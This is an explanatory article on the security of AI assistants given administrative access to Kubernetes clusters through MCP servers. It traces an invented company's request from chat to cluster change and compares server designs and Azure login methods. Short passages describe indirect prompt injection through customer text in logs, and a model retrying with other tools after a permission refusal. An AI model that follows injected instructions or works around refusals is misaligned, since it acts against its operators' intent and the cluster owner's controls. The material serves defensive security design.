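# Security risks of AI assistants with administrative access to Kubernetes clusters

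## What is a Kubernetes assistant, and what does it work with?

A Kubernetes assistant is an AI application, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude or Cursor, that is connected to a Kubernetes cluster. An engineer types a question or an instruction in ordinary language, and the assistant looks up the state of the cluster or changes it. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a set of machines, called a cluster, and manages the machines as one system. Many companies rent it as a managed service, such as Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), Amazon's Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) or Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). The assistant usually connects to the cluster through a small program that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Microsoft released one for AKS, called AKS-MCP, in August 2025. Amazon, Google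 and Red Hat offer their own.

The security risk comes from the privileges of the identity the assistant connects with. The *AKS-MCP* README warns that anyone who can call the project's tools effectively has the full Azure and Kubernetes privileges of the identity AKS-MCP runs under. What those privileges allow depends on how a cluster works.

### The parts of a cluster

Lampwick is an invented company of eleven people that sells lamps through a web shop. Its cluster on AKS has four machines, called nodes, which run containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs. Kubernetes manages containers in units called pods, each made up of one container or a few that share a network address. Lampwick's checkout service, which takes the payments, runs as three identical pods so that the shop can keep selling if one crashes.

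Kubernetes starts Lampwick's checkout pods automatically. It works from a Deployment, a record in the cluster specifying that three copies of a given version of checkout should be running. Kubernetes keeps comparing that record with what is actually running and corrects any difference. If someone deletes one pod, Kubernetes soon replaces it, but deleting the Deployment removes all three pods and Kubernetes does not replace them.

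Lampwick divides its cluster into namespaces, which are named compartments for objects: `storefront` for the web pages, `checkout` for payments, and `monitoring` for the tools that watch the rest. Permissions can be limited to one namespace, but by default pods from different namespaces share the same nodes, and they can reach each other over the network unless somebody adds rules against it. The `checkout` namespace also holds a Secret, the Kubernetes object for passwords and keys. This one contains the database password and the key for the company's payment provider. Kubernetes returns these values in an encoding that anyone can reverse, so anyone with permission to read the Secret can learn the password and the key.

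Nearly every read and every change passes through one component, the API server. Engineers normally reach it with kubectl, the standard command-line program. When Dana, Lampwick's only operations engineer, types `kubectl get pods -n checkout`, kubectl sends a request to the API server and prints the list that comes back. It reads the server's address, and either credentials or a method for obtaining them, from a file called kubeconfig on Dana's laptop. One kubeconfig can cover several clusters, and the currently selected entry (the "context") determines which cluster receives a command. An assistant can change the context. *Kubernetes*, a catalogue copy of the README for mcp-kubernetes, Microsoft's server for Kubernetes clusters in general, includes a sample request to switch to the production context.

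The API server checks each request against role-based access control, or RBAC. A role lists permitted actions on kinds of resource, such as reading pods or updating Deployments. It has no effect until a binding attaches it to a person, a group or a service account (a Kubernetes identity for programs). RBAC rules can only grant permissions, so a request fails when no binding allows it. The binding also sets the scope: a RoleBinding in `checkout` gives rights only in that namespace, whereas a ClusterRoleBinding gives them in every namespace and over objects that belong to none, such as nodes. The built-in role cluster-admin permits every action on every resource, and Dana has it across the whole cluster because there is nobody else to fix things at night. Red Hat's installation guide, *MCP server*, gives customers two commands for setting its server's access. The one it recommends for most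 uses binds the server to the built-in `view` role, which covers most objects but not Secrets. The other, for full access, binds the server to cluster-admin. The two commands differ in little more than the name of the role.

### Two control planes

Kubernetes RBAC governs only requests that go through the API server, so it doesn't cover many of the operations that can be performed on a managed cluster. Microsoft runs Lampwick's API server, and in Azure the entire cluster is a single resource, alongside the company's networks, virtual machines and databases. Azure Resource Manager, the cloud provider's management interface, creates, resizes, upgrades and deletes that resource.

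Lampwick's cluster has two control planes, each with its own permissions. Deleting the checkout Deployment takes a request to the API server, which Kubernetes RBAC can block. Deleting the cluster itself takes a request to Azure Resource Manager, which checks permissions with Azure RBAC, a separate system, so Kubernetes RBAC can't block it. Amazon and Google divide permissions the same way, using IAM (identity and access management) on the cloud side. An Azure identity with the right permission can also request a kubeconfig and use it to get into the cluster.

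AKS-MCP works on both the cluster and Azure resources outside it. Its `call_kubectl` tool runs kubectl commands, and its `call_az` tool runs Azure command-line commands, including ones for virtual machines and other resources outside the cluster. Microsoft's *Connect your Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) cluster to AI agents* states that Kubernetes RBAC and Azure RBAC constrain everything the server does. That is accurate, but it is reassuring only to the extent that the server's permissions are narrow. By default the server inherits the user's permissions, which in Dana's case are broad.

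### The Model Context Protocol

A language model produces text and cannot contact a cluster by itself. MCP standardises the software that connects the two. The assistant application, such as an editor with Copilot, contains an MCP client for each MCP server it connects to. The server offers tools and carries out the calls to them. It can also offer read-only data and prompt templates, but the tools matter most here.

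When a client connects, it can request a list of tools with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The application passes this list to the model together with the user's message. The model may then write a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments. If Dana asks whether checkout is healthy, the model would likely call `call_kubectl` with the argument `get pods -n checkout`. The server runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write its answer.

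Tools vary a lot in breadth. Red Hat's server has tools such as `pods_list` and `pods_delete`, and an administrator can tell roughly what each can do from its name. AKS-MCP by default offers the broad `call_kubectl`, which can list pods or remove a namespace depending on its argument. The maintainers of mcp-kubernetes, which has a tool of the same name, favor this design because a single tool takes up much less of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. However, an administrator can learn very little from the tool list about what the assistant may do.

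Assistants commonly connect to a server in one of two ways. Over stdio (standard input and output, which programs on the same machine can use to exchange text), the assistant application starts the server as a subprocess on the user's own computer. The server doesn't listen on a network port, and it can use the user's existing logins on that computer. Over HTTP, the server is a network service that many people and programs may be able to reach, so it needs a way to check who is calling. Google's hosted GKE server requires callers to authenticate through OAuth, a standard for delegated access, and refuses plain API keys, according to Google Cloud's *Use the GKE remote MCP server*. Amazon's hosted EKS server combines both methods. According to AWS's *Getting Started with the Amazon EKS MCP Server*, a proxy on the user's machine communicates with the assistant over stdio, signs requests with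 the user's AWS credentials and forwards them to a server that AWS runs.

Microsoft's product documentation for AKS-MCP conflicts with the project's README. The documentation explains how to install the server inside the cluster and reach it remotely over HTTP. In the README, the maintainers support only stdio, rule out HTTP and in-cluster installation, and refer to the removal of the remote transports. The README is kept with the code and is the better guide to what the program does now, but a team that follows the product documentation will try to set up a deployment the maintainers no longer support.

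The model receives tool output as text, just as it receives the user's request. In indirect prompt injection, content that the assistant reads, such as a log line, contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them.

### What people use the assistants for

Troubleshooting was the first use for Kubernetes assistants. Microsoft's *Announcing the AKS-MCP Server* explained that an assistant could tell people how to check a cluster's health but often lacked the access to check it. It also said that customers had repeatedly described AKS problems as hard to diagnose. Its sample questions include why a node is not ready and whether a network rule is blocking DNS traffic. Red Hat's server includes a ready-made health check that gathers node conditions, container restart counts and the past hour's warnings for the model to interpret. Google suggests asking for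 a Deployment's configuration or the progress of an upgrade.

Users request changes in the same chat box where they ask questions. In Microsoft's announcement, the assistant scales a payments service to five replicas and confirms the result. AWS suggests using the assistant to create a new cluster or deploy an application to the `production` namespace when write access is on. These are vendors' suggestions, not measurements of use, but they show how easily a user can go from asking a question to requesting a change. At Lampwick, Dana might ask why checkout is slow, read that its pods are short of memory, and tell the assistant to give them more.

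### The main servers

Most of the servers are open source, and they differ in how they execute calls and what they allow by default.

The community project mcp-server-kubernetes needs kubectl on the machine, according to the README copy in Archestra's *MCP Server for kubernetes management commands*. Glama's catalogue entry *mcp-server-kubernetes* lists its non-destructive mode as off by default. Red Hat's kubernetes-mcp-server makes API calls directly rather than through a command-line program, according to Cloud Native Now's *Red Hat Readies an MCP Server to Help LLMs Manage Kubernetes*. Users have to set its read-only mode themselves, according to the README copy in Archestra's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Kubernetes and OpenShift*. Red Hat also packages a server for OpenShift, its Kubernetes platform, as a technology preview that it does not recommend for production.

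Azure MCP Server, which covers AKS among other Azure services, is a much broader product than AKS-MCP. Version 2.0 had 276 tools for 57 Azure services, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026).

EKS has two servers. One is the hosted server, which is still in preview, and the other is an open-source server from AWS Labs. The open-source server starts in read-only mode unless the user adds a flag to allow writes. A second flag gives access to logs and events. AWS Labs' sample configuration for the Kiro editor sets both flags, so a user who copies it does not get the read-only default.

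Google's GKE pages are inconsistent about whether the hosted server is read-only. The guide describes the server as giving read access and tells users to connect to an address ending in `/mcp`, or to another toolset's address. But Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists tools at the main address that create, update and patch clusters and the Kubernetes resources in them. The tools for deleting clusters and node pools are at a separate address, and another address is read-only. The guide has users take a viewer role, so write attempts should fail for anyone who follows it exactly, but that protection would not apply to someone who connects with a project owner's login.

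| Server | Maintainer | How it runs commands | Default access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKS-MCP | Microsoft | Starts `az`, `kubectl`, `helm` and similar programs on the user's machine | Read-only |
| mcp-server-kubernetes | Community project | Relies on an installed `kubectl` | Read and write, including deletion |
| kubernetes-mcp-server | Red Hat | Calls the API server directly | Read and write |
| Azure MCP Server | Microsoft | Offers structured tools for Azure services, locally or from a self-hosted server | Not stated in the 2.0 announcement |
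| EKS MCP server, open source | AWS Labs | Runs its own tools on the user's machine | Read-only |
| Amazon EKS MCP Server, hosted | AWS | Forwards calls through a local proxy to a server at AWS | Depends on the caller's IAM permissions |
| GKE remote MCP server | Google Cloud | Receives calls over HTTP at Google | Read and write tools at the main address; the caller's IAM permissions decide |

The last column mixes limits enforced by the assistant's server with limits enforced by the Kubernetes API server. If Dana installs AKS-MCP with its default settings, it rejects write commands but still runs under her login, which has cluster-admin rights. If Lampwick instead installed Red Hat's server with the recommended `view` role, the assistant might well see a tool for deleting pods, but the API server would refuse the call.

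## How does a typed request become a change in the cluster?

Lampwick's checkout pods start crashing, and Dana types "checkout is failing, fix it" into Copilot. AKS-MCP is running on her laptop in read-write mode because she wants the assistant to make repairs as well as suggest them. A few minutes later, the checkout Deployment has a higher memory limit and Kubernetes is replacing the pods.

The request passes through the editor, the model, AKS-MCP, kubectl and the API server. Most of these steps include a check, but each check uses only part of the information a person would want before changing a payment system.

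### The model chooses a tool

The editor sends the model Dana's sentence and AKS-MCP's tool list, which includes a schema for each tool's arguments. The schema for `call_kubectl` has one field, `args`, which holds the text of a kubectl command. The schema for `call_az` has a field for a complete Azure command and an optional field for a time limit.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the prompt and context. Dana didn't name a namespace or a remedy, or say whether "fix it" includes restarting things, so the model has to interpret those parts of her request. It also can't see the cluster when it starts, and the tool list doesn't show that Dana's login has cluster-admin rights.

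So the model would probably begin by reading. It might call `call_kubectl` with `get pods -n checkout` and learn that all three pods keep restarting. A second call, to describe one of the pods, returns the label `OOMKilled`, which means that the system killed the container for using more memory than its limit of 256 mebibytes. The model then writes this call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
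  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "call_kubectl",
    "arguments": {
      "args": "set resources deployment checkout -n checkout --limits=memory=512Mi"
    }
  }
}
```

The call contains the command, but not Dana's sentence or the model's reasons for doubling the limit. Under the current specification, a real request also includes metadata, omitted here, about the protocol version, the client application and its capabilities. The metadata can identify the editor that sent the call, but not what the user asked for. The call doesn't name a cluster either.

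### The editor may ask for approval

Before sending the call, the editor may show it to Dana and wait for her to accept it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the user its arguments before sending it. The protocol does not prescribe how an application interacts with its user, so Dana's editor and its settings determine whether she sees the command.

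If she does see the command, she can compare it with what she meant, which no later check can do. The memory command is easy to judge, at least for someone who knows kubectl, but others are harder. The AKS-MCP README gives `apply -f deployment.yaml` as an example of a valid argument, but the approver would see only the file name, not the change described in the file. Commands for Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, have the same problem on a larger scale, since one line can install or alter dozens of objects.

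Editors can use tool annotations to decide when to ask for approval. These are hints a server attaches to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it can destroy something. AKS-MCP added them in version 0.0.15, according to NewReleases' *Azure/aks-mcp v0.0.15*. They don't help much with `call_kubectl`, because an annotation describes the whole tool and this tool can both list pods and delete namespaces. An editor that relies on the annotation alone must either ask about every `get pods` or let every command through. The defaults favour asking, since clients should assume a tool without annotations can make changes, according to the Model Context Protocol project's post on annotations (2026).

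Asking for approval every time is less safe in practice than in theory, because a troubleshooting session can involve a dozen reads before the first change, and a tired engineer may well approve that change without reading the prompt. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which proposes a security design for AI agents on Kubernetes, identifies approval fatigue as one drawback of relying on human review.

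### AKS-MCP checks the text and starts kubectl

AKS-MCP receives the string and checks it against its settings, chiefly the access level and any list of permitted namespaces. It would reject this command in read-only mode but allows it in read-write mode.

In this check, AKS-MCP examines only the wording of the command, which includes the word `set`, the namespace and the new limit. The wording doesn't show how much memory the nodes have free, or whether this checkout service takes real payments or is a test copy.

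AKS-MCP then starts kubectl as a subprocess, much as Dana's terminal would. kubectl connects as Dana to whichever cluster her kubeconfig currently selects. If she left the context set to a test cluster, the command goes there, even if she meant it for production. Sending a command meant for the test cluster to production would be worse. Microsoft lists a misconfigured context as a likely cause when the local server can't reach a cluster, but there is no error if the context points to the wrong cluster and the connection works.

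kubectl turns the command into HTTP requests. In this case it first fetches the Deployment, works out what has to change, and then sends a patch. Simplified, the patch looks like this:

```http
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/checkout/deployments/checkout
Authorization: Bearer ...
Content-Type: application/strategic-merge-patch+json

{"spec": {"template": {"spec": {"containers": [
  {"name": "checkout",
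   "resources": {"limits": {"memory": "512Mi"}}}
]}}}}
```

The first line gives the action and the object, and the `Authorization` header carries Dana's credential. The body holds the only part of the Deployment that changes.

### The API server checks the identity, the action and the object

The API server processes the patch in stages, and the Kubernetes documentation lists authentication first. The server usually examines the request's headers or a client certificate to establish a username and, with some methods, the user's groups. If it can't, it returns error 401. Here the request carries Dana's credential whether she typed the command or a model wrote it, so the server establishes her username in both cases.

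The API server then checks whether the request is authorised, using the username, the requested action and the affected object. Dana wants to patch a Deployment in `checkout`, and cluster-admin permits that. A cluster can have several authorisation modules, and approval from any one is enough. If all of them refuse, the API server returns error 403.

Authorisation doesn't depend on what the patch contains. As Podala Narasimha points out, RBAC cannot allow an identity to scale Deployments but forbid it to scale them to zero. This matters to Lampwick because it can't make any sales without checkout pods.

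The third stage, admission control, can make such distinctions. Admission controllers are modules that can inspect an object's contents, modify the object or reject the request, and a single rejection stops the request. Lampwick could use one to refuse any checkout Deployment with zero replicas, or any memory limit above a gigabyte. But admission controllers don't act on requests that only read objects. If the model requests the Secret containing the payment provider's key, authorisation is the API server's last check, and a cluster-admin always passes it.

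An admission rule can also depend on who sent the request. Podala Narasimha gives a sample rule that stops agents from deleting workloads or scaling them to zero, and it applies only to service accounts in a namespace reserved for agents. At Lampwick this rule would never take effect, because the assistant sends its requests under Dana's name. To restrict the assistant, she would have to give it a separate identity or accept the same restrictions on her own work.

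Once the patch has passed admission, the API server validates the resulting object and writes it to its object store. The server has had access to the identity, the action, the object and the new contents, but it has not received the words "checkout is failing, fix it" or any reason for the change. If the model had doubled the limit because it misread the pod description, the API server would have received the same patch.

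### Controllers and the kubelet change the pods

The API server replies to kubectl as soon as it has stored the new Deployment, while the old pods are still running. The Deployment controller, which keeps pods in line with their Deployment, detects the difference and starts replacing the old pods gradually. The scheduler assigns each new pod to a node, and the kubelet, an agent that runs on every node, starts its containers. With three replicas and the default settings, Kubernetes adds one new pod, waits until it is ready, removes an old one and repeats this until it has replaced all three.

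These components work from the stored record and have no information about where it came from. They can fail, for example if a new pod crashes on startup, but they don't check whether the change was sensible.

The order of events also affects what the assistant can report. When kubectl updates the Deployment, it prints a message, which AKS-MCP returns as the result of the tool call. The message confirms only that the record has changed. If the model takes it as proof that checkout works again, it may tell Dana so several minutes too early, or when the fix has failed. To check whether the fix worked, the model has to read the state of the pods again.

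### Tool output goes back to the model

AKS-MCP passes every result back to the editor, which adds it to the model's context. The model then either answers Dana or calls another tool. Podala Narasimha's threat model starts from this loop, so it treats anything a tool returns as a possible influence on the model's next choice of tool and arguments.

Dana never mentioned memory. The model raised the memory limit because one label in a pod description pointed to a memory problem. If the logs had been full of refused database connections, the model might have restarted the database or edited a network rule in response to the same request. When Dana approves a request as open as "fix it", much of the instruction comes from what the assistant reads afterwards.

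The model also receives refusals as text. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This helps when the model has misspelled a namespace, but it can also lead the model to try a different command or tool to get the same result after the API server has refused a request for lack of permission. The task continues after a refusal unless the model or the user stops it.

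Some of the text comes from outside the company. If the checkout program logs customers' delivery notes, a request for its logs puts those notes into the same context as Dana's instruction, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. One of the protocol's annotations indicates whether a tool deals with external parties. The Model Context Protocol post advises treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. `call_kubectl` is hard to classify on that basis because the cluster belongs to Lampwick, but its logs can contain text typed by customers.

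### All calls share one identity

AKS-MCP runs as one process with one identity, and every tool call goes through it, whether Dana asked for the command or the model chose it after reading a log. If another program gained control of her editor, its commands would run the same way. AKS-MCP does not authorise callers individually or sandbox their commands, so the commands can do whatever Dana's account can do.

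The shared path leads to both the Kubernetes and Azure control planes. If the model diagnoses undersized nodes and uses `call_az` to add machines, the request goes to Azure Resource Manager under Dana's Azure login and skips the API server's three stages. An admission rule that protects checkout from a bad patch therefore can't block an Azure command that deletes the whole cluster.

Even kubectl commands can take a different route. Version 0.0.15 of AKS-MCP added an option to run them with AKS's run-command feature, which sends them to the cluster through Azure's management interface. A security check on one route doesn't automatically cover another, and the developers added a separate check for this one in the same release, according to NewReleases.

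Because of this design, the *AKS-MCP* README warns that anyone who can call the tools holds the server identity's full privileges. The maintainers tell users to treat this access as "equivalent to handing over a shell that is already logged in". They add that in read-write or admin mode, a caller can use kubectl or Helm to read Secrets, create tokens for service accounts and deploy arbitrary workloads. They regard this as inherent in a tool that runs command lines and don't claim that the access level prevents it.

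`call_az` does not accept the pipes, redirects, semicolons or command substitution that a shell uses to combine commands. This makes it less convenient than a shell but hardly less powerful, because the model can make one call after another and copy what it needs from each result into the next command.

The warning may be less serious than it sounds for a single user on a laptop. The README notes that a person or process in control of Dana's local client or its configuration could normally run the same commands without AKS-MCP, so an intruder on her laptop gains little from it. But AKS-MCP also lets a model choose commands to run under her privileged login, based partly on text that other people wrote. The warning is much more serious for a shared server, which the maintainers don't support, because people who lack Dana's rights could then use them.

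### Some servers call the API directly

Red Hat's server calls the API server directly and needs no other program on the machine, according to *Kubernetes MCP Server*, a catalogue copy of its README. In Dana's trace, this would remove the subprocess and the command line. The model would fill in separate fields, and the server would build the HTTP request from them. That eliminates mistakes caused by kubectl interpreting a string in an unforeseen way, and it prevents a caller from adding an unexpected kubectl flag.

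The API server handles a request from an assistant much as it handles one from a person. The same credential maps to the same username and passes or fails the same checks. If Dana ran Red Hat's server with her own kubeconfig, it would have cluster-admin rights, just as AKS-MCP does.

A server with direct access can still have broad tools. Red Hat's server can run a command inside a pod, start any container image and install Helm packages. MKP, another open-source server that bypasses kubectl, has general functions that read and apply any kind of resource the cluster supports, according to its page on pkg.go.dev. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a narrower tool, `kube_get`, on Google's hosted GKE server. It only retrieves resources, which the caller can filter by type, name, namespace and label.

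### One general tool is harder to restrict than many narrow ones

Microsoft's servers used to have narrower tools. In May 2025, mcp-kubernetes, which AKS-MCP includes, offered a separate tool for almost every kubectl verb. The README preserved in pkg.go.dev's *mcp-kubernetes* (2025) lists 11 tools for reading, 15 for writing and 5 for administrative work such as emptying a node before maintenance. The project later grouped these into six or seven tools, and by default it now has only `call_kubectl`.

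Version 0.0.12 of AKS-MCP adopted the single kubectl tool and moved simple Azure commands to a new component. It also enabled Helm and two networking tools, Cilium and Hubble, by default. Users previously had to request these three, according to NewReleases' *Azure/aks-mcp v0.0.12*. Administrators can still select components individually, and the `USE_LEGACY_TOOLS` setting restores the older tools.

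The difference in scope is especially large on the Azure side. The older `az_aks_operations` tool has 21 named operations, all for AKS clusters or the Azure account. `call_az` accepts almost any Azure command, though the project blocks a few.

Narrow tools are easier for administrators and editors to control. An administrator can remove a deletion tool from the list. An editor can let a user give standing approval to the tool that reads pods and still prompt for approval each time the tool that deletes them is called, whereas standing approval for `call_kubectl` covers both. A scaling tool's schema could require at least one replica, so that the server could reject a request for zero before contacting the cluster. To enforce the same rule on `call_kubectl`, the server would have to interpret the command line, including flags and abbreviations, exactly as kubectl does.

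But narrow tools can still do a lot of harm. The non-destructive mode of mcp-server-kubernetes disables deletion but leaves `kubectl_scale`, `kubectl_apply` and `kubectl_patch` available, according to the copy of its README at Archestra. Scaling a checkout service to zero replicas stops payments just as deleting it would. Podala Narasimha uses the same example to argue that a list of permitted tools is necessary but insufficient, because the arguments passed to a permitted tool can be dangerous.

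Tool names can also be misleading. AKS-MCP's older set of tools includes `kubectl_diagnostics`, which the README lists for every access level. This tool reads logs and events, but it also covers `exec`, which runs commands inside a container. The May 2025 version of mcp-kubernetes put `exec` in a separate tool, grouped with the write tools. Anyone who relies on narrow tools has to check what each one includes.

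Microsoft's developers moved to the general tool because it saves context and handles tasks that no specialized tool covers. The *mcp-kubernetes* maintainers give no figure for the context saved. The broader coverage is valuable in troubleshooting, since Dana can't know in advance which kubectl command the next failure will require.

Lampwick could switch AKS-MCP back to the older tools and lose some of that flexibility. Dana could then see more easily what the assistant was about to do, and her editor could treat some operations differently from others. But the tools would still run under her login, and in read-write mode the older `kubectl_resources` tool can delete the checkout Deployment with the same cluster-admin rights as `call_kubectl`.

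## Does it matter how the assistant authenticates?

AKS-MCP doesn't have to run under Dana's login. The *AKS-MCP* README lists five ways to log in to Azure, and four of them use an application's or machine's identity instead of a person's.

All five methods produce an access token, a signed piece of text from Microsoft Entra ID, Azure's sign-in service. The Azure command-line program, `az`, attaches this token to its requests. Azure generally accepts the token from anyone who presents it, so a thief can use a stolen copy on another computer until it expires. The methods differ in how an identity gets its token, which determines how hard it is for someone else to get one.

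### Service principal with a client secret

A service principal is an application's identity in Entra ID. Here it logs in with a client ID, which works like a username, and a client secret, which works like a password. AKS-MCP uses this method when it finds three environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts): `AZURE_CLIENT_ID`, `AZURE_CLIENT_SECRET` and `AZURE_TENANT_ID`. The last identifies the company's Entra ID directory. AKS-MCP passes the values to `az login`, which sends them to Entra ID and receives an access token that usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes. When the token expires, `az` uses the secret to get another. Nobody has to approve the login or enter a code from a phone.

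This secret is easy to copy. Someone has to put it in a shell startup file, the editor's MCP configuration or a similar place before AKS-MCP can receive it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists insecure configuration files as one of two routes by which long-term credentials typically reach MCP servers, and describes both as open to theft. The README's login command also passes the secret as an argument, and on many Linux machines other users can read a running program's arguments. `az` then saves the secret in the user's home directory, unencrypted on Linux and macOS, so deleting the variable doesn't remove it from the machine.

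Storing credentials in environment variables doesn't protect them from an attacker who can run code as the server. Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026) describes how a researcher got an older version of Azure MCP Server, Microsoft's broader product, to run his code. He could then read the server's Azure credentials from its environment variables and use them without being limited to what the server's tools allow.

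The company chooses the client secret's expiry date when creating it, and the Azure portal allows up to two years. Until it expires, anyone with a copy can use it from anywhere, unless the company revokes it or restricts where the application may sign in. Azure's logs record the application's name, so if Lampwick's deployment pipeline uses the same service principal as the assistant, both appear under one name.

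### Workload identity

With workload identity, a pod logs in using a short-lived token signed by its cluster, so nobody has to store a secret. In Microsoft's (2025) guide to running an MCP server on AKS, the administrator first creates a cluster that publishes the public keys for checking the signatures on its tokens. The administrator then creates a managed identity, which is an Azure identity whose credentials Microsoft looks after, and gives it Azure roles. Finally, the administrator links it to one Kubernetes service account so that Entra ID will trust tokens the cluster issues for that account.

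According to Microsoft's *Mutating Admission Webhook*, an admission controller adds the token to the pod as a file when the pod starts and sets environment variables including `AZURE_CLIENT_ID`, `AZURE_TENANT_ID` and `AZURE_FEDERATED_TOKEN_FILE`. AKS-MCP reads the file and passes the token to `az login`. Entra ID checks the token's signature against the cluster's public keys and confirms that the service account is the one the administrator registered, then returns an access token for the managed identity.

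The Kubernetes token lasts an hour by default, and the kubelet replaces the file before the token expires. A thief who copies the file has to exchange the token for an access token within that hour, but the access token then lasts about 24 hours.

Processes in the same container can usually read the file. Kubernetes 1.19 loosened its default permissions because programs that didn't run as root couldn't open it, according to Microsoft's *Known Issues*. A node administrator can also read it, and anyone allowed to start pods in the namespace can get a token by starting one with the same service account. Azure's logs show the managed identity's name, which distinguishes the assistant from everything else as long as Lampwick doesn't use that identity for another program.

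According to its README, AKS-MCP accepts a token file only at the exact path `/var/run/secrets/azure/tokens/azure-identity-token`. The README doesn't give a reason. The check probably guards against someone pointing the variable that sets this path at another file, whose contents AKS-MCP would then pass to `az` as a token. The check also caused trouble for legitimate users. Version 0.0.16 included a fix to accept the path that AKS's own managed webhook uses, according to NewReleases' *github Azure/aks-mcp v0.0.16*, but the README still gives only one path.

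Workload identity is poorly suited to the current AKS-MCP because the token file it needs normally exists only inside a pod, and the maintainers no longer support installing the server in a cluster. A team that uses this method is probably running an older version or an unsupported setup.

### User-assigned and system-assigned managed identities

An administrator can attach a managed identity to an Azure virtual machine. If `AZURE_CLIENT_ID` is the only one of these variables set, AKS-MCP logs in with the user-assigned managed identity that has that client ID. To do this, `az` requests an access token from the metadata service, a web address that only software on the machine can reach. The request needs no password because Azure can identify the machine it came from and check which identities are attached to it.

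The underlying credential is a certificate that expires after 90 days, and Azure replaces it after 45, according to Microsoft's *Use a managed identity in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*. Dana never handles this certificate, and Microsoft's *Sign into Azure with a managed identity using the Azure CLI* lists as a benefit that the credentials "aren't even accessible to you". The certificate is inaccessible, but any process on the machine that can reach the metadata service can request an access token, whichever user account it runs under. On an AKS node, this often includes the pods, unless an administrator has blocked the service's address. A pod that logs in this way gets an identity attached to its node, and every other pod on that node may share the same identity.

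The access token lasts about 24 hours and works outside the machine. Detaching the identity doesn't cancel tokens Azure has already issued. Microsoft describes a similar delay when a customer changes a cluster's own identity. The control plane components keep using the old identity until its token expires, so the switch can take several hours. Removing the identity's roles normally stops a thief faster, because Azure checks roles on each request.

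AKS-MCP uses a system-assigned managed identity when `AZURE_MANAGED_IDENTITY` is set to `system`. The login process and token lifetime are the same as with a user-assigned identity. But a system-assigned identity belongs to one machine and is deleted with it, while an administrator can attach a user-assigned identity to several machines. A system-assigned identity appears in the logs under its machine's name, whereas investigators who find a user-assigned identity there may have to check several machines.

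Neither kind works on Dana's laptop, since it isn't an Azure machine and has no metadata service to ask.

### An existing CLI session

If none of the variables for the other methods is set, AKS-MCP uses the existing `az` login. Dana runs `az login`, signs in through her browser and confirms with her phone. Entra ID gives `az` an access token, which usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes, and a refresh token, which `az` exchanges for new access tokens without involving her. The refresh token lasts 90 days by default, and Entra ID issues a new one as `az` uses it, so the session can continue for months unless she logs out or a company rule makes her sign in again.

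`az` keeps these tokens in Dana's home directory. It encrypts them on Windows but by default stores them as plain text on Linux and macOS. Other programs running under her account can use the tokens by running `az`, without copying them. Azure's logs show Dana's name for both her own commands and the assistant's.

Microsoft's advice differs by project. The AKS-MCP maintainers recommend the user's own login, with only the permissions the user needs. pkg.go.dev's *azure-api-mcp* (2026), which documents the component that runs Azure commands for `call_az`, strongly recommends workload identity for production because it separates the agent's permissions from the user's. The recommendations differ because the first is meant for one trusted person at a workstation and the second for a server in a cluster. For Lampwick, using Dana's login avoids creating another secret, but she repairs everything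 at night, so she can't easily reduce her permissions to what an assistant needs.

| Login method | Where the credential lives | How long it lasts | Who else could obtain it | Name in Azure's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service principal with client secret | Environment variables, configuration files and files saved by `az` | Secret: up to two years if created in the portal. Access token: 60–90 minutes | Anyone who can read those files or the server's variables | The application |
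| Workload identity | Token file in the pod | Kubernetes token: one hour by default. Access token: about 24 hours | Processes in the container, node administrators, and anyone who can start a pod with the same service account | The managed identity |
| User-assigned managed identity | Certificate held by Azure | Certificate: 90 days, replaced after 45. Access token: about 24 hours | Any process that can reach the machine's metadata service | The identity, which several machines may share |
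| System-assigned managed identity | Certificate held by Azure | Same as for a user-assigned identity | Any process that can reach the machine's metadata service | The machine |
| Existing CLI session | The user's home directory | Refresh token: 90 days by default, renewed with use. Access token: 60–90 minutes | Programs running as that user, and administrators of the machine | The person |

### A leftover variable can replace a person's login

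AKS-MCP gives Dana's login the lowest priority. One of its functions tries to log in automatically from environment variables, according to pkg.go.dev's *azcli* (2026), and the README puts the service principal first in the login order.

Suppose Dana creates a second account that can only read Azure resources, logs in with it and starts her editor. Months earlier she tested Lampwick's deployment pipeline on the same laptop, and her shell startup file still sets the pipeline's three variables. The pipeline's service principal has the Contributor role for the company's entire Azure subscription, so it can change or delete nearly everything there. The editor inherits the variables and passes them to AKS-MCP, which logs in as that service principal. Dana believes the assistant is using her read-only account and can't change anything in Azure.

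AKS-MCP checks each login by running `az account show --query id`, which returns the subscription ID. This doesn't reveal the switch, because Dana's restricted account and the pipeline use the same subscription. To see which identity is active, she would have to run `az account show --query user` after AKS-MCP has started.

The switch can also affect Dana outside the editor. By default, all terminals under her user account share one `az` profile, and a new login becomes the active one in all of them. The next Azure command she types herself may run under the pipeline's identity.

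If only `AZURE_CLIENT_ID` remains, AKS-MCP tries a managed identity, which fails on a laptop but can succeed on an Azure virtual machine. If someone adds a client secret to a pod that already has the workload identity variables, AKS-MCP tries the secret first.

Microsoft's documentation makes the order harder to predict. In its August 2025 announcement, Microsoft described AKS-MCP as using `DefaultAzureCredential`, a part of its programming libraries that checks environment variables, managed identities, `az` logins and possibly a browser login. A machine's managed identity could then take precedence over a person's login without any variable being set, whereas the current README requires a variable to select a managed identity. The README still describes AKS-MCP as connecting through those libraries, so some tools may follow the older order while `az` commands follow the newer one. By default,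 azure-api-mcp uses a different order, trying workload identity first, then managed identity, then an existing session. It uses a client secret only if someone selects that method. The AKS-MCP README doesn't explain how this order relates to its own.

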